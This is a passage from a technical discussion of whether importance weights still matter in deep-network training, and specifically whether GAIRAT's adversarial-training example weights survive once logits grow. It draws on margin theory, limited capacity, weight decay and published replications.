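so the weight has the same effect as reducing the gap by ln w. For a weight of 256 this is 5.5. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all its logits, and as the gaps grow from 5 to 50 to 500, a fixed shift of 5.5 ceases to matter. For linear classifiers, earlier theory shows that the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which depends only on where the points lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning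 on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading on toy data and on CIFAR-10.

Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier ends at the same boundary if some classifier can separate the classes despite the attack. So the objection also applies to adversarial training, as long as the network can fit every attacked image.

GAIRAT assumes that a network cannot fit every training image under attack. If the attack still fools the network on some images, enlarging all the logits raises the loss on those images, so the logits stop growing. The example weights then determine which images the network fits at the expense of others. Results from late in training support this assumption. Even in a run long enough to overfit, a sizable share of the images still had a loss of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of at most 0.61 for the correct class.

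The usual recipe's weight decay and short training also suggest that example weights can have an effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty on the parameters, which is closely related to weight decay, restored some of the example weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training. GAIRAT's networks use weight decay and train for 100 to 200 epochs, not 1,000. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that when training is finite, example weights can still affect generalisation through the margin.

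GAIRAT's weights are also far more extreme than a ratio of 256. In the example batch they differ by a factor of more than 20,000, which is equivalent to shifting the logit gap by about 10 and effectively removes the guarded images. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class had a lasting effect, whereas weighting did not.

Limited capacity therefore answers the objection. But if weights matter because the network cannot fit everything, emphasising some images must reduce accuracy on others, and GAIRAT's results under AutoAttack are consistent with this. The explanation also implies that the effect of any weighting should shrink as networks grow or train for longer, which an experiment with one weighting scheme and several network sizes could check.
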